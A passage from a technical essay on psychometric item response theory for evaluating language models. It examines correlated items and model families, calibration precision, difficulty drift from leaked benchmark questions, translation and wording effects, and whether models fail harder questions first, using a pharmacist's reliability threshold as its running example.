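Kish's formula shows roughly how much correlation between related models reduces precision. Suppose 3,500 models belong to 50 families of 70, and residuals on an item correlate at 0.1 within a family. The design effect is 7.9, so the sample is as informative as about 440 independent models, and the true standard errors of the item values are 2.8 times the reported ones. If calibration gives a discrimination of 1.5 with a reported standard error of 0.05, the true standard error is about 0.14. The 95% range for the distance between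 a model's ability and its 90% threshold then widens from 1.4–1.6 to 1.2–1.8. Giving the tested model more questions would not narrow this range.

Large model families can also bias the difficulty estimates. If a popular base model never learned a fact, hundreds of its descendants may miss the item that tests it, and the item will look hard even if most other families answer it correctly.

One check on ATLAS is fairly reassuring about this bias. Li and colleagues removed all 321 models in the Mixtral family and calibrated ARC on the other 3,296. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.091 for the Mixtral models, compared with 0.084 in a random split. The error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. The item values transferred quite well to one unseen family, but this doesn't show how precise those values are.

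### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to label each item with its passage, template or underlying fact, and use at most one item from each group in a test. A test could then draw at most 588 items from DROP instead of 9,622. A pharmacology bank with only 60 items might run out before the test was precise enough.

Labels cover only the links that someone has noticed. Q3 can help find others, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a better cut-off than a fixed 0.2. The method simulates answers that satisfy local independence, analyses them in the same way as the real answers, and flags real pairs whose Q3 is larger in absolute value than 95% of the simulated values. This cut-off accounts for Q3's bias in small samples. But it still flags 5% of independent pairs, so someone has to read about 250 of them in a bank of 100 items.

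Testers can also merge linked items into one item with a graded score. This keeps all the answers, but testers then have to ask every item in the group and need curves for partial scores.

Another option is to keep the items separate and model the group. The curve gets an extra term, *u*, for how much better or worse a particular model does on that group than its ability predicts:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(θ − b) + u)))

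Luo, Jiang and colleagues used similar terms for 41 groups of items with the same correct answer. Two models' totals differed by only 14 items, but removing the estimated effect of the answer key moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. The researchers had 5,761 answers from each model. An adaptive test with 40 answers can't estimate 41 extra terms well, so it would have to take their typical size from calibration and report a wider interval.

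*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard large-sample formulas for those intervals fail when questions are grouped and the test has fewer than a few hundred items, and favours a Bayesian model that includes the groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model with one variance for all groups is only approximate when the questions on some passages are much more repetitive than those on others.

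Related models can be handled similarly, by giving each model family the same total weight or by adding a term for each family. Hardy and colleagues add a term for the account that submitted the model, because models from the same account often share undocumented training choices. The submitting account explained about 9% of the variation in scores, and the base architecture explained about 4%.

Counting each model family as one test-taker leaves dozens instead of thousands, which is few for estimating three parameters per item. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for standard corrections to work properly. Linked items would also be harder to detect. With one model from each of 54 families, the 99th percentile of Q3 would be about 0.32 by chance alone.

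A tester who can't identify the groups can ask more questions. With a design effect of 1.5, getting the true standard error down to 0.3 means continuing until the reported one is 0.245, which takes about 50% more questions. But the extra questions have to come from new groups. If questions on one passage correlate at 0.2 after accounting for ability, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than five independent questions.

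## Whether question difficulties can be estimated and stay valid

An adaptive test treats each item's difficulty and discrimination as known, but they are estimates. Errors in them carry over to the reliability threshold, and asking the new model more questions doesn't remove them. The estimates can be wrong from the start if they were calibrated on too few models, and they can become wrong later, for example when newer models have seen the questions during training.

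### Many items and few test-takers

Examination boards calibrate a modest number of items on thousands of people, but AI researchers often have thousands of items and far fewer models. Extra items don't make up for the shortage of models when estimating difficulty. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding items mainly improved the ability estimates, while adding models improved the item estimates.

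The table shows roughly the best precision an analyst could get for an item of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1.5. It assumes independent models whose abilities are normally distributed and known exactly. The true distance from a model's ability to its 90% threshold is 1.46, and the last column gives the distance calculated when the discrimination estimate is one standard error too high or too low.

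| Models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination | Calculated distance to 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 3,500 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Real calibrations do worse, because they estimate the models' abilities from the same answers and because many of the models are related. Easy items, the ones a pharmacist most wants to know about, are harder to calibrate than average ones. Only about ten models in 100 would miss an item with a difficulty of −2, so its curve would depend on those ten failures.

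Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods on this kind of data. They took item values and model abilities from six benchmarks and simulated answers under three common IRT models, covering 18,000 conditions in total. The two classical methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the abilities each model might have, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks.

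The other two methods handle large benchmarks more easily. Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with a simpler approximation, and the fourth method trains a neural network with separate branches for models and items. Such methods can give unreliable item values and rankings when there are few models or when their abilities aren't normally distributed, both of which are common. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the neural method on 11 benchmarks with answers from only 12 models, so each item had only 13 possible scores.

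*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports a similar problem with about 100 models. Variational inference worked when the curves differed only in difficulty, but when they also differed in discrimination, the starting assumptions outweighed the data and the researchers had to switch methods.

According to Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers gave poor item estimates. They advise analysts to simulate answers from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover the values they put in. Bulut did this for coding agents, using simulated leaderboards with 27 or 54 test-takers, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, that correlation still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 per task. The simulated tasks also had equal discriminations,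 so the check doesn't show whether so few test-takers are enough to estimate discrimination.

Differences in discrimination, the slope of a question's curve, hardly affect how models rank. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Bulut compared curves that all had the same discrimination with curves whose discrimination was estimated separately for each task. The separate estimates fitted the results of 166 agents better, but the two sets of abilities correlated at 0.995. Discrimination has more effect on a threshold, such as the difficulty at which a model has a 90% chance of success. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight safety benchmarks. If they ranged from 0.5 to 5, the 90% threshold would be 4.4 units below a model's ability for the items with the lowest discrimination and 0.4 units below it for those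 with the highest.

### Why adaptive tests choose overestimated items

An adaptive test selects the items that appear most informative, and information rises with the square of discrimination. The test therefore tends to favor items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. If it chose items at random, errors in their discriminations would partly cancel.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random into two halves and calibrated the items on each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half, then checked the same items in the second. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

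Such large errors can arise when an item divides the models perfectly, with every model above some ability succeeding and every model below it failing. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. Perfect divisions are more likely in small samples. The researchers added priors, starting assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. The top 25 items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

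If items matched to a model's ability keep only 28% of their discrimination, they provide only 8% of the calculated information, and the true standard error would be 3.6 times the reported one. Even with priors, the AdvBench figure implies a standard error about 1.5 times what the test's stopping rule allows.

Choosing items for their high estimated discrimination also biases the threshold. Suppose a bank has 100 items whose true discrimination is 1.5, and calibration on 100 models gives each estimate a standard error of 0.33. The ten highest estimates will average about 2.1. A tester who uses that value will put the 90% threshold about 0.4 too high, at a difficulty where the model is right only 83% of the time. With 3,500 independent models, the ten highest estimates would average only about 1.6. Analysts can also avoid the bias by choosing items on one set of models and estimating their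 discrimination on another, but that halves a sample that is often too small already.

### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

No test-taker has answered a newly written question or one that a pharmacist has just typed, so its difficulty can't be estimated from past answers. One solution is to predict difficulty from the wording. A language model turns the text of each calibrated question into a list of numbers, and a second model learns which numbers go with high difficulty. The second model can then estimate the difficulty of a new question.

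Learning to predict a question's difficulty from its text requires many calibrated questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, calibrated more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets on 183 models and published the difficulties. "Amortized" means that they spread the work of calibration over later questions by learning to predict difficulty. They used Rasch's model, so the published values don't include discriminations. On held-out answers, a right answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one 83% of the time. That figure is for the calibrated difficulties, and predictions from text alone would be less accurate.

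*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) took another approach. It trained language models to predict which options test-takers at each ability level choose, then estimated the item parameters from the resulting curves. The estimated guessing parameters had a correlation of 0.48 with the true ones. This was far higher than simpler methods achieved, but it explains less than a quarter of the variation. The paper calls predicting difficulty one of the hardest tasks in computational psychometrics.

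Errors in predicted difficulty matter more for a single question than for a test, where they partly average out. Suppose predicted difficulties correlate at 0.7 with true difficulties, which have a standard deviation of 1. The typical prediction error is then about 0.7. If a pharmacist asks questions with predicted difficulties exactly at the model's 90% threshold, and the discrimination is 1.5, the model will get about 86% right. About one question in six will be so hard that the model's chance of answering correctly is below 76%, and the pharmacist won't know which ones.

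### What an unnoticed shift does

Suppose every item in a bank becomes easier by 0.5 for new models, and nobody updates the difficulties. A model of ability θ then succeeds with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − (b − 0.5)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a((θ + 0.5) − b)))

The second form is the curve for a model with ability θ + 0.5 on the original items. The test will therefore overstate every new model's θ and threshold by 0.5. More answers from the same bank can't reveal the mistake, because the curves still fit perfectly.

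The higher threshold is correct if the items became easier because developers taught their models more pharmacology, since new questions will also be easier for those models. If the items became easier because the bank's questions leaked into the training data, similar new questions will be as hard as before. With a discrimination of 1.5, a model would then be right only 81% of the time at its supposed 90% threshold.

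Testing agencies usually compare versions of a test using anchor items, which appear in both versions and whose difficulty they assume hasn't changed. Weber, Becker and colleagues, psychologists at Saarland University, describe these as a common denominator that each version has in addition to its own items. Suppose ten anchors had an average difficulty of 0.2 in the old calibration. A new calibration uses stronger models and sets zero at their average ability, so the same anchors now average −0.4. Adding 0.6 to all the new difficulties puts them back on the old scale, a step called linking. If a non-anchor item was at 1.0 in the old calibration and is at 0.0 after linking, it has become one unit easier relative to the anchors.

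Bad anchors bias the comparison. If two of the ten had leaked and become two units easier than the other eight suggest, the new average would be −0.8. The analyst would add 1.0 instead of 0.6, and every new model would look 0.4 better than it is relative to older ones. The usual remedy is to remove anchors whose difficulty has shifted differently from the rest and then link again. But if all the anchors have become easier by the same amount, none stands out, and the shift can't be distinguished from real improvement in the models.

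Weber and colleagues point out that, for diagnosing people, the correlation between estimated and true values often matters more than the size of the errors. For reliability thresholds, the size of the errors matters more, because if every estimate were too high by 0.5, the correlation would still be perfect but every threshold would move.

Detecting such an error takes an outside reference. Archived language models can help provide one because they are no longer trained. They can answer both the questions in the old bank and newly written ones, which they can't have seen in training, and their answers put both sets on one scale. If a new model then has a higher estimated ability on the old questions than on the new ones, it has probably seen some of the old ones or close copies.

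### New generations of models

Li and colleagues tested whether the ATLAS calibration still worked for newer models. They calibrated ARC, the set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Testing models from an unfamiliar family hurt the estimates less than testing models released later. With looser stopping rules, the ability error for the held-out Mixtral models was slightly lower than in the random split.

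These results suggest that the items kept roughly the same difficulties relative to one another. They can't rule out a uniform shift, because the short test and the full bank used the same item values. If every ARC question had become easier by 0.5 for the later models, both ability estimates would have risen by 0.5 and the error would have stayed the same. The accuracy check wouldn't reveal the shift either, because the higher θ would correctly predict the higher score.

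Testing a model that is stronger than all the calibration models raises another problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* warns that the items no calibration model answered correctly all get practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items and can't tell the harder ones from the easier ones. The paper therefore recommends updating the calibration regularly. Bulut's data include 27 software tasks, out of 500, that no calibration model solved.

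The 90% threshold may still fall among items that older models could answer, and a tester can count failures on those items directly. The usual adaptive test would instead draw most of its questions from the items whose difficulties are least certain.

### Leaked questions

A leaked question is easier for models that have memorised it than for others of equal ability, so leaks are a form of differential item functioning (DIF). The obvious check is to compare models that could have seen a benchmark with "clean" models that couldn't. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on the 12 models from *Lost in Benchmarks?* and found no clean models for nine of the 11 benchmarks. A set of 69 models had only a few clean ones, all old and weak. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending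 on how it was averaged over the items.

Xiao and Cheng therefore compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to paraphrases. A model should do equally well on both if it has the skill, but worse on the paraphrases if it has memorised the originals. But some paraphrases are harder than the originals. On HellaSwag, even clean models did about 21 percentage points worse on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap found in a clean base model.

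They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Training on the test questions raised scores on them by an average of 19 points relative to scores on the paraphrases, while training on legitimate practice questions had no clear effect. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a third set of newly written questions exposed them.

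Among 47 public models from 2024 or earlier, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The largest gap, a sign of memorisation, was 16 points for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, but 95% of the gaps were below 4 points. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is largely uniform, raising scores without changing the order. Their data show that contamination differs little between these models, but they subtract the gap in a base model, so any inflation shared with that model would not appear in their measure.

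If memorisation inflates every model's score equally, their ranking doesn't change, but a threshold calculated from those scores can be unsafe. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions at some difficulty right without memorisation, and memorisation raises this to 79%, about as large a rise as the deliberate leaks caused. With a discrimination of 1.5, its estimated ability rises by 0.6. At the difficulty where it is then estimated to get 90% right, it would get only about 79% of new questions right.

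The harm remains even if the calibration models had memorised the same questions, so that the new model gains no advantage over those models. The leaked questions then get difficulty estimates that are too low. A pharmacist might decide that a new question is similar to the bank's questions just below the threshold and trust the model's answer, even though the leaked questions among them are easy only for models that have seen them.

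### Translations

A hospital in Madrid that translates an English item bank has to assume that the item values stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested this assumption on MGSM's mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven languages, with about 100 models answering each set. The researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then compared the difficulty of each remaining item in the other languages with its difficulty in English.

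On average, 48% of the MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items had significant DIF. The rate was highest for Swahili, at 63% for MGSM and 69% for MMLU. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, and by about 38 points for items with significant DIF. These shifts are in addition to any general drop in performance in the other language.

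Part of this may be because the DIF test assumed that all items had the same discrimination, or slope. If models are generally weaker in Swahili, their success rate drops more on steep items than on flat ones, and the test will show this as a change in the items' relative difficulties. Some of the flagged items may therefore be sound translations. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle translated questions more consistently.

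Discrimination transferred much worse than difficulty. The researchers measured how closely the order of the items matched across all 11 MGSM languages, where 1 is complete agreement and about 0.09 is expected for unrelated orders. With two-parameter curves, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. The Madrid hospital could therefore reuse the rough order of difficulty from English, but it would need new discrimination estimates to calculate a threshold. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than questions from other subjects.

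### Wording

Even in one language, a question's difficulty depends on its wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rewrite problems from three benchmarks without changing the answers, and another to check the results, leaving about 20 versions of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93% of the original GSM8K problems right. It got at least one version right for 99% of the problems, but the original and every rewrite right for only 38%.

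The 38% is less alarming than it looks, because 20 rewrites would be enough to produce a fall of this size if each independently had about a 5% chance of turning a right answer wrong. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, largely because a model that gets 93% right has only 7% left to gain.

More importantly for item banks, the eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewriting hurt performance most, so wording seems to change difficulty for models in general. Reordering paragraphs and addressing the problem to someone in a particular role, such as a doctor or chef, were among the most harmful changes, although neither affects the content. Pharmacists often ask their questions while describing a patient, so a threshold set using tidy exam questions could be too high for them. Calibrating several wordings of each question would help,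 as long as a test counts them as one group.

### Updates to the tested model

A new version of a model may have about the same overall score but miss different questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by more than 1.96 standard errors.

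By this measure, 21% of the questions changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with almost as many losses as gains. (Separate counts of Llama's gains and losses add up to 30%.) Many of the changes were large. Among the questions that changed reliably for Qwen, the success rate typically moved by 90 percentage points. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in psychology and economics.

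This isn't strong evidence that the items' difficulties drifted. If they had changed for models in general, the two families should have gained and lost on similar questions, but their changes correlated at only 0.11. Each update seems instead to change which questions a model can answer. The item bank may therefore remain valid even when an old ability estimate for the model does not, particularly in a domain where the new version got worse.

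Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations from each of four families of open models, none with more than 12 billion parameters, on benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores moved by 8 points on average between neighbouring generations, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. They recommend remeasuring these scores for every substantially new release. A hospital should also recheck its threshold each time, because even with a perfect item bank, no one can know how an updated model will perform without testing it.

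### Keeping an item bank up to date

Maintaining a question bank requires data on how models answered each question. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) argues that AI evaluation can't become a rigorous science without such data. A published percentage score can't be used to recalibrate a question or check whether it has become easier. Maintainers also need new questions, a secret store of unused ones, and a regular supply of models to answer them.

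The number of new models limits what the keepers can detect. With answers from 20 independent models, the standard error of a typical question's difficulty is about 0.35, so a shift of 0.5 in one question could easily be chance. Relying on one answer per question is also risky. In Cacioli's data, asking Llama once, with randomness turned off, missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it did flag weren't reliable.

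Checking a single model for inflation also takes many questions. Suppose the keepers estimate its ability separately from old and fresh questions and compare the two estimates. If every question has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty close to the model's ability, they would need about 110 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 0.5. This is several times the length of the adaptive tests that made the bank attractive, but the keepers could do the check once and share the result with every hospital that uses the model.

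A question bank calibrated on people, such as the Chinese medical one, doesn't need language models to set its difficulties. If its questions leaked to models, the difficulties estimated from students' answers would stay the same. Later groups of students could also calibrate new questions, which would provide the outside reference needed to tell whether models scored higher because questions leaked or because the models improved.

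Recruiting students to try every new question is slow, and language models are still imperfect substitutes. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that models simulating examinees estimated poorly how difficult questions were for humans. The estimates improved substantially when each simulated examinee had a profile of skills it had and hadn't mastered.

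Item values calibrated on humans also may not apply to language models at all. A discrimination value estimated from students describes how quickly their success rate rises with ability, and the curve may be flatter or steeper for models. Researchers could look for DIF between the two groups, but this again requires many models. With the 38 that took the full Chinese bank, an item's difficulty would have to differ between the groups by at least about 0.7 to be detected, which is more than three times the standard deviation of difficulty in the whole bank.

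## Whether models fail harder questions first

If a model misses easy questions while solving hard ones, no difficulty threshold can separate the answers a pharmacist can trust from the ones that need checking, however well the item bank is maintained.

The ability estimate wouldn't show this. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions at difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and a model gets 80% right at every level. Because the discriminations are equal, the estimate depends only on the total score, so the model gets an ability of about 1.65, the same as a model that solves nearly all the easy questions and about a third of the hardest. Its calculated 90% threshold is 0.19. The curve predicts 97% correct over the three levels below that threshold, but the pharmacist would get one wrong answer in five.

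### Harder for people or harder for models

The same questions can rank quite differently by how hard they are for people and how hard they are for language models. Difficulty for people is estimated from students' answers or someone's judgement, and difficulty for models from the answers of other models. A pharmacist can roughly judge how hard a new question would be for people, but not how hard it would be for a model.

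When researchers estimate a question's difficulty from models' answers, average success has to fall as difficulty rises, because the estimate mostly reflects how many models missed the question. In MEDIRT, the medical test with a separate scale for each topic, Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 between a question's estimated difficulty and the share of models that got it wrong.

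The effect appears even when no question is harder than another. Suppose 20 models answer every question by tossing a coin, and someone ranks the questions by how many models got them right. The models will average about 64% on the "easiest" quarter and 36% on the "hardest". If a different group of models had set the order, the same 20 would average about 50% at every level. A falling average is therefore no evidence that models fail harder questions first. It is more useful to measure how far individual models depart from the order, preferably one they didn't help to set.

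### Evidence for a common order

The simplest order is a Guttman scale, in which each model solves every question up to its own level and none beyond it. A stronger model then solves everything a weaker one does, and each model's threshold falls at the same difficulty whatever success rate is required. Robert Mokken's looser version requires only that a model's chance of success never rises as questions get harder.

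Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, looked for this pattern because their method of shortening benchmarks relies on it. They estimated one difficulty for each question in MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They then ran 20 models repeatedly on each benchmark and plotted each model's success rate against difficulty. All the curves had a similar shape. Success was high on the easiest questions, dropped around a certain difficulty, and stayed low on harder ones. The drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models.

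This is good evidence for a rough common order. Part of the fall is automatic if the same 20 models helped to set the difficulties, but chance alone wouldn't produce such clear drops. The test is still too lenient to establish a threshold. Huang and colleagues contrast their result with an extreme alternative, in which two models with equal scores solve entirely different questions. They judge the fit by eye from moving averages, which blend each question with its neighbours. A model that missed one in ten easy questions at random would still show a high line followed by a drop. Their fitted formula also includes other terms that let a model depart from the common order, and the plots don't show how large those departures are.

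Counting how many models solve each question can't show whether models fail harder questions first, either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 305 questions to 15 models. All 15 models solved 95 of the questions, none solved five, and some but not all solved the other 205. The paper takes this split as a sign of differences between particular models, but a perfect Guttman scale would also produce it, since only the stronger models would solve those 205 questions. A count of how often a strong model missed a question that weaker ones got right would be more useful.

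### Models that do better on harder questions

In MEDIRT, Luo and colleagues divided the questions into five tiers of difficulty to look for individual models whose success rate didn't fall as questions got harder. GPT-5's success rate fell steadily, reaching 65.8% in the hardest tier. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third of the 71 models overall, got 88.5% right in the easiest tier and 98.1% in the next, then declined. In all, 35 models did at least as well in some tier as in the next easier one.

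Many of these reversals could be chance. If a model's true success rates are 96% and 94% in two neighbouring tiers of 100 questions each, it will do at least as well in the harder tier about 30% of the time. Of the 36 reversals that Luo and colleagues list, 21 were between the two easiest tiers, where good models get nearly everything right. The median gain from the easier to the harder of those two tiers was 2.4 points.

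Another 14 were between the two hardest tiers, where weak models mostly guess, so their accuracy is unlikely to fall much further. The lowest-ranked model, a seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the rise is weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

The codex-mini result is harder to dismiss. Luo and colleagues don't give the tier sizes, but the published percentages limit the possibilities. If the two easiest tiers had 52 questions each, codex-mini missed six in the first and one in the second. Seven misses would split at least that unevenly, in that direction, about one time in 18 by chance, which wouldn't be surprising for the largest gain between those tiers among 71 models. But some other models gained only half a point, which is impossible with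 two tiers of 52, so at least one tier must be larger. If each had 208 questions, codex-mini would have missed 24 and then four, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

The questions could still be responsible. Strong models can sometimes miss an item with very low difficulty if its discrimination is also low. At Codex-mini's average ability of 1.97, the two-parameter formula gives a 92% chance of a correct answer on an item with difficulty b = −2 and discrimination a = 0.6, but 99% on a harder item with b = −1 and a = 1.5. MEDIRT's screening allowed discriminations of about 0.5, so the easiest tier may contain items like the first. This would also explain why 14 of the 24 highest-ranked models had a reversal at the same step. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 answered the same questions without a reversal.

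Luo and colleagues suggest that models with reversals respond to how familiar a question looks rather than how difficult it is, but they leave the cause open. They advise checking for reversals before using a model in medicine, which is sensible whatever the cause. Codex-mini reaches 90% accuracy only on questions above the easiest tier, so someone who trusted it on everything below a calculated difficulty threshold would get more than one wrong answer in ten on the easiest questions.

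### Flagging improbable patterns

Comparing tiers uses only averages, while the person-fit statistics mentioned earlier use the whole pattern of answers. The best known of them is l_z. It starts with the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the probability of a right answer at the model's estimated ability. The statistic then compares *l* with its expected value *E* and standard deviation *S* for a model that follows the curves:

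l_z = (l − E) / S

A strongly negative value means that the answers are much less probable than they should be. A common cut-off is −1.96.

Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 95% chance of answering each of ten easy questions correctly and a 35% chance on each of ten hard ones. One model gets all ten easy questions and three hard ones right. Another gets seven easy and six hard ones right. Both score 13, so if all the questions have equal discrimination, both models get the same ability estimate and the same threshold. But l_z is 0.8 for the first model and −4.0 for the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second model's three mistakes on easy questions, where the curve predicts an average of 0.5.

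A domain report could print l_z next to the ability estimate and withhold the threshold when the value is too low. But a low value doesn't identify the cause. It can result from a gap in the model's knowledge, or from the model having memorised some hard questions from a leaked test. Unexpected successes also lower l_z, although only unexpected failures make a threshold unsafe.

In MEDIRT, Luo and colleagues used a version of the statistic called Zh and found low values at every level of ability, especially among weak models. Most of the low values among weak models occurred where the model had correctly answered three or more questions that fewer than 20% of models solved. Those models may have guessed well, which wouldn't put a pharmacist at risk the way missing a routine question would. The report should therefore also list the easy questions the model missed, so that a pharmacist can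 read them.

### Questions that people find easy

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how hard exam questions were for students and for 21 language models. They used questions that large numbers of students had already tried. They fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers to rank the questions by difficulty, then measured the rank correlation with the students' order.

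| Questions | Rank correlation | Hardest third for students: solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for students: missed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The medical correlation mostly reflects how few questions the models missed, so it is less alarming than it looks. More than 90% of the models solved three-quarters of the medical questions, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The last column is more reassuring, since almost no question was easy for students and hard for most models.

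The table doesn't rule out gaps in a single model's knowledge. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the 667 medical questions right, which leaves about 36 wrong. If those were spread evenly across difficulty levels, about 12 would be among the third of questions that students found easiest. Each would appear in the last column only if most of the other models missed it too.

Outside medicine, there are clear cases of questions that people find easy and models miss. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared 39 configurations of three model families with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. About 91% of people found "data" when it was available, but the models missed it 94% of the time. Most of the configurations were fairly small Qwen models that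 found few words of any kind, but at that miss rate, most of the stronger ones must have missed it too. Difficulty for people and for models still correlated at 0.28 to 0.42. The models obviously know the word "data", so these failures show trouble searching for words by their letters and don't show that models lack basic facts.

Studies from November 2026 give mixed evidence on whether models fail harder questions first. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-4.1 solved 79% of the puzzles that all three human attempts had solved and 31% of those that all three had missed. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three had missed.

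*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on simple questions and found that they tended to do worse on the types people found easier. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images. The result probably overstates the difference, because the researchers wrote all the questions to make models fail, and the people and the models answered different sets. Such a test can show that models fail some easy questions, but not how often a user such as a pharmacist will encounter them.

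A model can have information about which questions people find difficult and still fail questions in a different order. In Li, Chen and colleagues' study, the models' predictions of difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple linear models to predict difficulty from the internal activations of 60 language models. For problems from an American mathematics competition, the best linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for people.

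A model's own difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to which questions it will fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings otherwise barely tracked their success.

### Whether the easiest questions are safe

A model can fail harder questions more often and still make too many mistakes on easy ones. If its success rate is 85% on the easiest questions and falls steadily as they get harder, there is no difficulty level at which it answers 90% correctly.

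The best-known evidence for this problem comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. Success fell as difficulty rose, but models also got some of the easiest questions wrong. The only near exception was GPT-4 in science, which answered the easy questions almost perfectly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest level of any task, after correcting the science scores for guessing.

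Those models are now old. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These models are also old, and hand-picked examples don't give an error rate.

Apparent failures on easy questions also need checking, because the answer key may be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from a set of simple benchmarks. In most of the original benchmarks, those questions had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. But almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

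More recent results suggest that the problem is smaller but remains. On the final questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that all four human raters had solved, models averaged 89%, even though the questions were meant to trip them up. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. The assistants did worse on questions that the annotators considered harder, as a threshold requires, but they also failed about 13% of the checks on the 34 easy ones, so their combined score was below 90% even at the easy level. A specific model may do better, and a hospital can find out by asking it easy questions from its own wards.

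### Common and rare facts

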